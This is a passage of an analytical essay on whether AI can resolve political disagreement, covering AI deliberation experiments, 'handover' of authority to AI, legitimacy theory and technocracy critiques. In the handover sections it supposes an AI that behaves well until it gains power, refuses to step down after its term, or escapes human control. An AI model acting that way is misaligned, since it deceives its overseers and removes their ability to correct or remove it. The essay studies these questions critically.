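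But moral realism is a much weaker claim than the judgement argument needs. Slavery could be wrong as a matter of fact even if no fact settles whether the top rate of tax should be 40 or 45 percent. B and C might even both be morally acceptable, and people would then still need some way to choose between them.

Somebody would also have to recognize the right answer when the AI produced it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) points out that recent progress in AI reasoning has come mainly from training on problems with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody has a comparable test for whether one policy is fairer than another. Agreement among several AI models would be weak evidence that an answer is right, because companies train them on much the same text. Developers also influence what their models say about politics. *How will advanced AI systems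 impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) noted that leading models often refused to take sides on controversial questions, and that developers had to decide when a model should refuse.

The best evidence that an AI can find the right answer would probably be indirect. If an AI repeatedly reached moral conclusions that people with very different starting points came to accept after years of reflection, it would be reasonable to take its next conclusion seriously. But that test takes a long time, and a very persuasive AI might pass it without being right.

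MacAskill worries that people will avoid learning moral facts that conflict with what they already want. Goldstein and Salib answer that a group that refuses to talk to outsiders gives up the chance to spread its own views. They admit that their optimism depends on open discussion favoring true ideas over ones that are just catchy. Whether being right would entitle an AI to impose its answer is a separate question.

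### Could a computer do the market's work?

Economists have debated a less philosophical version of the judgement argument for about a century. They disagree about whether a central planner could decide what an economy should produce, even if everyone agreed that the aim was to give people what they want at the lowest cost.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought so. In the 1930s he proposed that a socialist planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left unsold. In "The Computer and the Market," published in 1967, he wrote that computers had made his task much simpler because they could solve the necessary equations in less than a second. The market now seemed old-fashioned to him, since it approaches the same solution by trial and error.

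The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the hard part of planning an economy is getting the information. The relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular places and moments. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

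AI strengthens Lange's side of this argument, since it can gather and analyze far more data than any planning office could. Goldstein and Salib accept that computers have made it easier to combine information people have already revealed. They doubt that AI could take over the market's other function, eliciting information that people can't put into words. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. On the strongest version of this view, some of these facts don't exist until people make choices.

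Suppose the owner of the bakery wonders whether customers would pay $6 for a rye loaf with figs. An AI could analyze everything they have bought. But a customer who has never seen such a loaf may not know what she would pay until it is on the shelf beside a plain one for $4. The AI could test a few loaves at different prices, but it would then be using a small market to get the answer, not replacing the market.

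A modern follower of Lange could say that AI will predict what a buyer would choose well enough to make the trial unnecessary. Online shops already make money from such predictions, and better models will make the predictions more accurate. They will probably work best for products similar to ones people have already bought, and worst for new inventions, which account for much of the growth in living standards.

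Goldstein and Salib add that even a planner with all the information could not make everyone better off than a market does, if the market has no monopolies, uncompensated pollution or other failures. That is a demanding condition, and even when it is met, the argument doesn't settle how resources should be distributed. Policies B and C could both be efficient in this sense, since moving from either to the other makes somebody worse off.

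People's political opinions may change when they think them through. A voter who tells a pollster that she supports a job guarantee may never have considered what it would cost or who would assign the jobs. After an evening of arguing about it, she may want something else. If she does, an AI that had acted on her answer to the pollster would have given her the wrong policy.

### Experiments with AI in deliberation

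The best-known attempt to use AI in such discussions is the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system picked the winner of this simulated election. Participants then voted on several of the best drafts, criticized the winning one and received a revised version.

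To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, asked one member of each to write the group's statement, and offered that person a bonus for doing it well. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI would do against a professional.

In the main experiments, the researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after the discussion, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't rise when people only read one another's opinions. It also seemed to rise when a human mediator had written the better statement, so the increase may come from mediation more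 than from AI.

The system gave weight to minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 percent of the members, and the first drafts gave their opinions a weight of 29 percent. After people criticized the drafts, the weight rose to 36 percent.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. This suggests AI mediation works less well on disputes where people have already taken sides, which is also where ideology matters most.

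None of these results shows that the groups reached the right answers. The system doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can agree on a misinformed statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from a critic, Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it.

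Another approach is to let AI models deliberate among themselves. Flechtner analyzed 1,320 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. He compared them with 660 runs in which the agents answered the same survey twice without discussion. The agents ran on models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. He measured whether the agents' differences made sense rather than whether they agreed, since reasonable people can discuss something well and still disagree.

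Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked several policies, before and after the discussion. The index measures how closely each pair's agreement on the considerations matches its agreement on the policies. If two agents' ratings have a correlation of 0.8 and their rankings have a correlation of 0.6, the gap is 0.2. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so this pair would score 0.6. A score of 1 means that every pair agrees on the policies exactly as much as on the considerations.

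The AI agents were as polite and thorough as people, but their index rose by only about 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle, where the index rose by about 0.24. The index fell on more contested questions, such as Swiss healthcare reform and how the Swedish city of Uppsala should treat begging. The agents began with about a third as much diversity of opinion as the people did. When Flechtner gave them a wider range of views based on real survey answers, their opinions started out more diverse than the humans', but the discussions didn't improve.

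The comparison is limited because the agents had only two rounds of discussion, while citizens' assemblies often meet for days, and because companies have since released much stronger models. A defender of the judgement argument might also say that AI agents start with similar views because they have already found the best answer. That is possible, but shared training data explains the similarity just as well, and agreement that results from shared training data gives no reason to trust the answer.

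*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tries a compromise in which each AI agent represents a particular person. At first, agents representing simulated people wrote policies on controlling groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because everyone was satisfied. When the researchers then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, real disagreement appeared.

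In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting such a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent to speak for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that made the decision alone. The last method, which is closest to the judgement argument, was the least popular, although satisfaction doesn't show which budget was best.

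People's own preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. An AI that had only recorded their opinions beforehand would have missed these shifts, which give some support to the idea that people work out what they want partly by participating.

The researchers ran another 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. Agents had more effect on the final budget if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, and the choice of AI model also mattered. None of these factors makes an argument better, and anyone who learned about them could use them to get a larger share of the budget. Anthis and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and recommend using such agents to amplify what people say, without replacing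 the people.

### Political superintelligence

The political economist Andrew Hall, who works at Stanford and advises Meta, makes a more ambitious case for AI in politics. His essay *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI to the printing press, which made information easy to get and, in Condorcet's view, led to modern democracy. AI makes information easy to analyze as well. Hall cites James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that American voters knew more about their representatives in places with better newspaper coverage, and that those representatives worked harder. He hopes AI will have a similar but much larger effect.

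Hall wants AI to help citizens and governments understand the world, to give everyone an agent that watches politicians and acts on their behalf, and to operate under rules that keep its owners from abusing their power. An agent could follow school board meetings, claim benefits its user had overlooked, or suggest how to vote. Hall says he does not mean a machine that "magically solves politics for us," and that no amount of intelligence can undo conflicts of values. He is therefore arguing for better-informed politics, and his proposal gives little support to the idea that politics will become unnecessary.

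Hall also acknowledges that the technology has a long way to go. He found that AI models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but not much of the established press. In another experiment, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. Agents that he gave dull, repetitive work became more likely to express Marxist grievances, which would be a problem for a conservative voter whose agent had done such work. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing else.

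Hall thinks researchers can solve these problems through experiments where failure does little harm. He considers ownership a harder problem. The companies that make the models control the agents and can alter them at any time, so a citizen who asks her agent to file a complaint against the company that built it can't be sure it will. Hall wants agents to owe their users something like the duty a lawyer owes a client, with technical safeguards that would expose any breach. No company currently offers that, and he doubts companies will give up much power unless governments, competitors or the public give them a reason to.

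## Should a trustworthy AI be given the decision?

The AI agents that Hall proposes would leave political decisions to citizens. Some people who work on AI expect or want a much more drastic change they call handover, which means giving lasting authority over the direction of society to an AI that people judge trustworthy.

Other uses of AI in government can look similar. Suppose the town where the bakers lost their jobs has to decide how much support to pay them. The council could use an AI in any of these ways:

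| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an amount | The council, which votes on the recommendation |
| Revocable delegation | Sets the amount every month | The council, which can take the job back at any meeting |
| Automated administration | Works out each person's payment from rules the council passed | Officials and courts, if it misapplies the rules |
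| Handover | Decides on the payments and on what the town should aim for | Nobody |

Automated administration can go badly wrong. From 2016 the Australian government used software to look for overpaid welfare. The software assumed that each person's income was spread evenly over the year, and more than 400,000 people received debt notices, though many of them owed nothing. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid or cancelled well over a billion dollars. The victims could challenge their debts in court, but after a handover no court could overrule the AI unless the AI agreed.

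### The case for handing over

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the idea in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He distinguishes several versions. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the science writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks he prefers the fifth, which he calls "God." If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the values they wanted, Alexander would let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit."

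Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five visions of handing over control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, a Parliament of Angels, a Night Watchman and God. The first name alludes to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish Republic. Its generals later removed several elected governments that they accused of betraying his principles. The Night Watchman alludes to a proposed form of government that would protect people from violence, theft and fraud and do little else. An AI with only those powers would leave schools, welfare and most taxes to people, so most ideological disputes would survive. An AI in the position of God could settle those disputes too.

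The argument for the God version is hard to dismiss. If an AI really shares people's values and understands the world far better than they do, people who overrule it will usually get less of what they want. Limits on its power would protect them only if they had misjudged it, and Alexander assumes they have already satisfied themselves that they haven't.

An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, makes a more explicitly moral case for handing decisions to AIs that reflect philosophically. It argues that they are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make an enormous moral error. This assumes that these questions have right answers, which is doubtful for many political ones.

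The essay also replies to the complaint that handover would disenfranchise people. It argues that far more beings may end up disenfranchised without a handover, because there could be great numbers of digital minds with no rights. One of the handover methods it presents as most promising is to give AIs basic political rights. But a company can copy an AI, so this method could concentrate power even though it sounds much more democratic than installing a god. In a country with 200 million voters, 201 million copies of one model would be a majority, and a single election could complete the handover.

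Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. The group recommends the scenario but does not predict it, and calls it the least bad plan it knows. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay would give people a much better chance to find out whether an AI deserved their trust.

Many people who expect handover don't want it. An unnamed engineer at a big AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any more, and he saw no alternative for humanity once it arrived. He was more afraid that everyone would die than of AI rule. Teslo was struck by how casually he said this, as if somebody else had already settled the matter.

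One conversation is weak evidence about an industry, but others report the same mood. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. He said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. That is one observer's guess, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, denies that the consensus exists.

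The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives the best argument for handover from a lack of alternatives. He dislikes handover, but every other arrangement people have suggested for a world with superintelligence seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. An arrangement might be unstable because of competition. If one company lets its AI make decisions in seconds while a competitor waits for a committee, the competitor has to copy it or fall behind. The only better plan Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence.

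This is a serious argument about what will happen if people build superintelligence. It doesn't show that the AI would have a right to rule, just as a general doesn't gain that right because nobody can stop his tanks. The *AI 2040* scenario also counts against the engineer's fatalism, because governments that can delay superintelligence by ten years have some choice about whether to build it.

### What Amodei has said about it

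In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asked how people would live once AI could do almost any work more cheaply than they could. He suspected that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He suggested that an economy of AI systems might give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans," based on a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He also mentioned an economy based on reputation points, and the chance that human work would stay valuable. He wrote that all these ideas had many possible problems and that nobody could know whether they made sense without much experimentation.

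Amodei listed this arrangement as a possibility and did not recommend it, but it would still be very political. Suppose Carla spends her days caring for her father, Ben practices the violin and Ann watches television. The AI would take a side on how people ought to live if it paid them differently, and on whether effort deserves a reward if it paid them equally. It couldn't settle this by appealing to human values, because Carla, Ben and Ann have different ones. The AI would be acting on beliefs about who should get what, so the arrangement would put one ideology in power without making ideology obsolete.

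Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objects to the passage for another reason. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he acknowledges Amodei's uncertainty but compares such AI systems to parents who look after their children's material needs and decide how to reward or punish them. He thinks this looks "rather close to a benevolent dictator." He adds that Amodei's title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, which inspired Californian computer hobbyists who hoped for nearly the opposite. They disliked IBM's giant machines and wanted small, cheap computers that would spread power.

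Barak argues that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, noting that its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He doesn't want anyone, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence, but he has no complete plan for preventing one. According to Mowshowitz, Barak believes that people will quickly lose control on the current path, and he doesn't know a good way to enforce the limit on the speed of progress that his approach requires.

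The argument became public in November 2026. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. She also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei thinks no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." Amodei said Mills's report had confused letting an AI govern with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

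Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks it's reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's plans, says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements, and doubts that the 2023 slide went through full corporate approval. On the public evidence, Mowshowitz seems right about Amodei himself. Even when Amodei said in the interview that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, he was talking about particular kinds of decision.

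His competitors have taken a similar position. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Being right and being in charge

Someone could accept that an AI would govern better than any parliament and still deny that it has the right to govern. The American philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known argument for this position in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He broke the old case for rule by the wise into three claims: political decisions can be better or worse by some true standard, some people know that standard better than others, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund was willing to grant the first two but rejected the third, because being an expert doesn't make anyone the boss. A surgeon who knows exactly what is wrong with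 a man's knee still needs his permission to operate.

Applied to AI, the objection runs as follows:

1. Anyone who makes decisions that bind others needs a justification that every reasonable person among them could accept.
2. "It knows best" is not such a justification, because reasonable people disagree about what is best and about who knows it.
3. Under a handover, the AI's authority would rest on its knowing best.
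4. The AI would therefore lack legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions, however good its decisions were.

The second premise could fail if the AI is good enough. After fifty years of excellent advice on every subject, perhaps no reasonable person could still doubt that it knew best. But a Catholic and an atheist might both admire its forecasts and still disagree about whether it understood what makes a life go well.

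Others reject the first premise. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that someone has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would. This is why a ship's captain entering an unfamiliar harbor should obey the local pilot, whether or not every reasonable sailor would agree. By the same reasoning, an AI that was wiser than people about everything might seem to have authority over all their decisions.

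But Raz added the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Most people would rather have a pharmacist choose the dose of their medicine, but they would rather choose their own husband or wife, even if a computer program would make fewer mistakes. So under Raz's theory, an AI has authority over political questions only if they are more like choosing a dose than choosing a spouse.

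Many people have wanted to govern themselves even if others might do it better. When the United States ruled the Philippines, the independence leader Manuel Quezon said that he would rather see a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. Proof that the Americans ran better hospitals would not have refuted him, because he had already granted that they might govern better. John Stuart Mill went further in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), arguing that even a perfectly good despot would harm people, because those who have no say in their common affairs stop thinking about them and gradually lose the ability to manage them.

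Self-government can justify accepting a worse government, but only up to a point. Most people who value self-government at all would probably give up one percentage point of growth a year to keep it, but they would not accept losing a city to nuclear war.

### Consent by vote

People could give an AI the justification it lacks by voting for it, so that its authority rested on their consent as well as its wisdom. At the moment they would almost certainly refuse. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular, and politicians have noticed the opposition. Mills quotes Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, as saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

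People who lose an ordinary election accept the result partly because they may win the next one. Even if opinion changed and two thirds of voters approved a handover, it would bind the losing side permanently. It would also bind everyone born afterward, and probably people in countries that had held no vote. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in, and a national referendum would not provide it.

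A fixed term would make the decision easier to reverse, but only if somebody could enforce it. In March 1933, with the Communist members arrested or in hiding, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. The law was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 the parliament consisted almost entirely of Nazis, who renewed it. An AI that deserved people's trust would presumably step down on time. But a fixed term is meant to protect voters who have trusted the wrong ruler, and an untrustworthy AI might refuse to go.

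Even if an AI were willing to hand power back, there might be nobody competent to take it. After forty years of government by AI, there might be no living politician who had ever written a budget. A reader commenting on the post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is necessary for a "handback" but probably not sufficient, because the larger risk is atrophy. The American aviation regulator had a similar concern in 2013, when it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because constant use of the autopilot could dull the skills they need when it fails.

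The voters would also have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy. They could study its record, but an AI that wanted power would have every reason to behave well until it had some. One hope is that experts could inspect an AI's source code. In a separate comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a reader objects that developers grow current models rather than build them, and that the models can't interpret their own inner workings any better than people can interpret their own neurons. Most voters would have to trust the experts, many of whom work for the companies that train the models.

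People who voted no might ask to be left alone, and democracies sometimes allow this. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school past the eighth grade. An AI could set aside land for people who refused its rule, and a benevolent one probably would. But the Amish won their exemption because they could challenge the state in court. People in the AI's enclave would have no other authority to appeal to if the AI decided that their independence was no longer wise.

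### Courts and central banks

Democracies already let unelected people make important decisions, such as setting interest rates. If the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee can do this legitimately, it seems arbitrary to object to an AI that forecasts inflation better than they do.

It would be arbitrary, but an AI in the committee's position would have much less power than one that had received a handover. The elected government sets the committee's target, currently 2 percent inflation. Parliament created the arrangement by ordinary law and could repeal it the same way. Ministers appoint some of the members, all members serve fixed terms, and people who think the committee has set rates too high can vote for a party that promises to change the target. All these checks could apply to an AI, which would make it a delegate whose power could be revoked.

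Courts are a better precedent, because judges do settle questions about ends, such as whether the law should permit abortion, and legislatures often can't overrule them. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax. Americans took 18 years to reverse the decision by amending the Constitution, but they didn't need the judges' permission. In 2022 the court overturned the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognized in 1973, after presidents opposed to that right had appointed new judges. Opponents of the 1973 ruling could campaign, march and vote against it for the 49 years it stood.

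An AI judge could fit into this system if people could amend the laws it applied and replace the judge with a different model, but this is a much less ambitious proposal than Alexander's God.

### When a refusal costs lives

The most uncomfortable reply is that people may die if humans insist on staying in charge. As Mills describes the argument, if an AI has proved that it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, people who still insist on keeping control are being unreasonable and perhaps immoral. Supporters of this view compare it to the case for letting cars drive themselves. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so if AI drivers prevented nine tenths of those deaths, keeping human drivers would mean about 36,000 avoidable deaths a year.

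That would be an excellent reason to let AI drive, but hardly a reason to let it govern. A legislature could permit the cars, set their speed limits and withdraw its permission if they began to crash. A cancer drug designed by AI would also work just as well if the AI had no political power.

But political decisions kill people too. In the summer of 1914, a small number of ministers, monarchs and generals took Europe into a war that killed more than 15 million people. They might have ignored even perfect advice from an AI, but an AI with the authority to stop them would have saved those lives.

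Estlund's own book contains some support for giving it that authority. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger has never agreed to obey her, but Estlund thinks that refusing would be wrong and therefore wouldn't free him from her authority. Perhaps it would be just as wrong to refuse an AI that could prevent a world war. However, the attendant's authority is limited to the emergency, and the passenger can see for himself that people need help. Her case supports giving an AI a narrow emergency power, much closer to the night watchman's than to God's.

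Democracies treat refusal in a similar way. An adult of sound mind may refuse a blood transfusion even if it means death, because the life at risk is their own. When a refusal endangers others, the state can step in. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine against Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an epidemic. Elected legislators had set the penalty, and he could challenge it in court. Under a handover, the AI would decide which refusals were dangerous, set the punishment and decide whether to hear the appeal.

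Anyone who counts the lives that handing decisions to an AI could save must also count the lives that could be lost by trusting the wrong one. Suppose a handover would save a million people a year who would otherwise die because governments ignored good advice, but an AI that people had misjudged would kill all eight billion. If the chance of misjudging it is 1 percent, the expected loss is 80 million lives, as many as the handover would save in 80 years. Delaying the handover by a year for more tests would mean a million more deaths, but it would be worth doing if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 0.0125 percentage points.

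Supporters of handover could make a stronger case by counting deaths from all causes, about 60 million a year. If an AI could prevent all those deaths, but only if it were in charge, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Most of the 60 million die of diseases, though, and an AI could find the cures without governing. Delay would be harder to defend if someone less careful might finish a more dangerous AI in the meantime, which is why the *AI 2040* plan depends on the United States and China both holding back.

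## Would a technical elite decide?

The people who build an AI could settle political questions without ever handing power to it. They choose what it aims for, what it refuses to do and who may use it, and everyone else may come to regard those choices as technical details. Critics who fear this make an argument with four steps:

1. People come to see a contested political question as a technical one.
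2. They leave it to experts, as they do with other technical questions.
3. Few people can build advanced AI, and most of them work for a handful of companies.
4. The values of those few people therefore settle the question, and nobody else gets to contest it.

Much simpler software shows how this can start. In 2018 Austria's public employment service announced a program that predicted how likely each unemployed person was to find work. The service planned to spend most on people with middling chances and less on those with poor ones. The program gave women and people over 50 lower scores because they had found jobs less often in the past. Whether to train a 55-year-old whom employers don't want is a distributional question, but the caseworker saw only a score. Researchers and journalists nevertheless challenged the program, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority ordered the service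 to stop using it, which led to years of litigation.

Each step of the argument needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People see the question as technical | Companies or officials present a choice between values as a calculation | They say openly that it is a choice and ask others to make it |
| Experts decide | Elected bodies adopt expert answers with little debate | Elected bodies often amend or reject them |
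| The experts are few | A few companies control the computing power and the best models | Many groups can build or alter comparable models |
| Their values settle the question | Results follow the developers' values even when most people disagree | Voters, courts, governments or competitors change the result |

The critics have written far more about why people mistake political questions for technical ones than about whether developers' values decide anything, which is harder to prove.

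### Habermas on technocracy

DeepMind's researchers named their mediation software after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology,'" Habermas described how the process begins. He distinguished work, in which people look for efficient means to a goal they already have, from interaction, in which they try to understand one another and agree on how to live together. This is close to Berlin's distinction between means and ends.

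Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, explains why Habermas thought modern societies lose sight of this difference. Governments focus on keeping the economy running, so politics becomes a matter of preventing breakdowns, and people spend less time debating what the economy is for. Science, industry and the state become so closely connected that society seems to develop according to the logic of technology, and efficiency becomes the only test of a good solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he concluded that elites who turn questions about the good life into problems for experts no longer need a public discussion of values.

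Habermas called this outlook technocratic consciousness. He thought it was "less ideological" than earlier ideologies and also harder to resist. People can reject the good society that socialists or nationalists describe, but technocrats claim only to offer solutions that work, so their critics seem to oppose solving problems. If Habermas was right, people who announce the end of ideology may actually be describing the success of technocracy, an ideology that is unusually hard to notice.

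The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objected that Habermas had conceded too much. Habermas considered technology a project of the whole human species, which has always made tools to extend the powers of the body. Feenberg replied that this makes the tools look neutral, when their designers have built particular social values into them. Oraldi partly defends Habermas, since a general human interest in controlling nature can exist alongside a company's interest in profit. But Feenberg's point is hard to dispute in the case of AI, because a chatbot's developers have to decide how it will respond when someone asks about abortion.

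### From central planning to AI

*AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, published in WIRED in March 2020, gave the critique of AI its best-known slogan. It was written by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, and the economist Glen Weyl, who both worked at Microsoft. The article began with the common fear that China would win the AI race because its companies could collect data freely, while the West insisted on privacy, supposedly "a luxury we cannot afford." How much privacy to give up for a technological lead is a question about values, but the fear of losing a race makes it seem to have only one sensible answer. Lanier later told UnHerd that how people describe the technology can affect their ability to handle it.

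Weyl and six co-authors developed the argument in more detail the following year in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). They examined the stated goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, found that all three wanted machines that would surpass people and work without them, and argued that this ambition leads to centralized power. If developers measure success by what a machine can do alone, they have a reason to put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible.

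Their example was the language model GPT-3. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. They calculated that Soviet investment in 1975 was roughly the same amount per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

The comparison proves little. In 2021 Norway's oil fund had about 500 employees and managed more than $2 billion per employee, yet hardly anyone thinks its staff rule Norway. The elected government sets the fund's rules and can change them. The important political question is whether anyone outside the small group can tell it what to do, and neither Gosplan's staff nor OpenAI's answered to voters. But Gosplan planned a whole economy, while OpenAI directed only its own spending and had to compete for customers.

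Siddarth and colleagues also argued, convincingly, that promises to share the wealth later aren't credible when the companies making them do little to share power while they build the technology. By the time redistribution comes to a vote, the people who would have to pay for it may be the most powerful in the country.

Other parts of their argument have held up poorly. They considered human-level AI a poorly defined goal and expected its pursuit to waste money that would do more good if spent on tools for human cooperation, such as Wikipedia. AI systems have since become far more capable than this suggested, which weakens the charge that the companies were wasting money but makes it more important who controls the systems.

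### Three ideologies from a computer game

The critics say the belief that AI can solve politics is itself political. In *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*, Weyl (2022) tried to show what this belief competes with. He borrowed three names from the strategy game *Civilization VI*, in which players choose a future form of government.

| | Synthetic Technocracy | Corporate Libertarianism | Digital Democracy |
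|---|---|---|---|
| Main hope | AI ends scarcity and most people's need to work | Cryptography and markets free individuals from the state | Technology helps diverse communities cooperate |
| Values | Optimization, abundance, science, economic equality | Individualism, freedom, enterprise, exit | Pluralism, compromise, participation, voice |
| Leading figures | Sam Altman, Scott Alexander | Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen | Audrey Tang, Jaron Lanier, Weyl himself |
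| Model cases | Singapore, South Korea | Hong Kong before 2017 | Taiwan, Estonia, Wikipedia |

Synthetic technocrats, as Weyl describes them, worry that AI might escape human control or that a few people might keep all the wealth it creates. But they consider both problems technical. They also hope the solutions will help prevent conflict among people. This hope comes close to the claim that AI will make ideology obsolete.

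The public statements of company leaders give only mixed support to the first step of the critics' argument. Altman's 2021 plan for an American Equity Fund, which Weyl lists among the camp's main texts, treats distribution partly as a design problem. But by 2026 Altman was predicting uncomfortable debates about distribution, and OpenAI left the choice among its policy proposals to the democratic process. Hassabis has never fitted the description well, since he doesn't want technologists to settle such questions alone.

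Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, returned to the three ideologies in "A Widening Gulf," a chapter of their 2024 book *Plurality*. They argue that for half a century technocracy has dominated the development of technology and libertarianism has dominated economic policy. Over that period, productivity grew more slowly and inequality rose. They also think the inventions that did the most for ordinary people, such as the personal computer and the internet, came from neither tradition, because these inventions helped people create and communicate instead of replacing them or freeing them from government.

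Weyl and Tang worry that AI lets small groups of engineers shape the rules of social life for billions of people. These engineers tend to be male and highly educated, and most work for the military or for companies that need to make a profit. But Weyl and Tang also blame democratic governments. Altman and Musk have said that they first sought public money for OpenAI and turned to private investors after repeated refusals. If that is right, AI is concentrated in private companies partly because of decisions by elected governments.

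### Democracy without the politics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that technologists' attempts to make AI more democratic, such as inviting a random sample of citizens to discuss how it should behave, usually miss the point. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell writes that many people in AI would prefer a version of democracy "that gets rid of the politics."

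Farrell and Han question the enthusiasm for mini-publics, small groups chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss a question calmly and make recommendations. They accept that such groups can be useful. But the participants are supposed to set aside their own interests and reason about the common good, while real democracies consist largely of organized groups competing for power and resources. In their view, democracy keeps that competition peaceful because the losers can go on bargaining and try again. Discussion in a mini-public doesn't give the losers a comparable reason to accept defeat.

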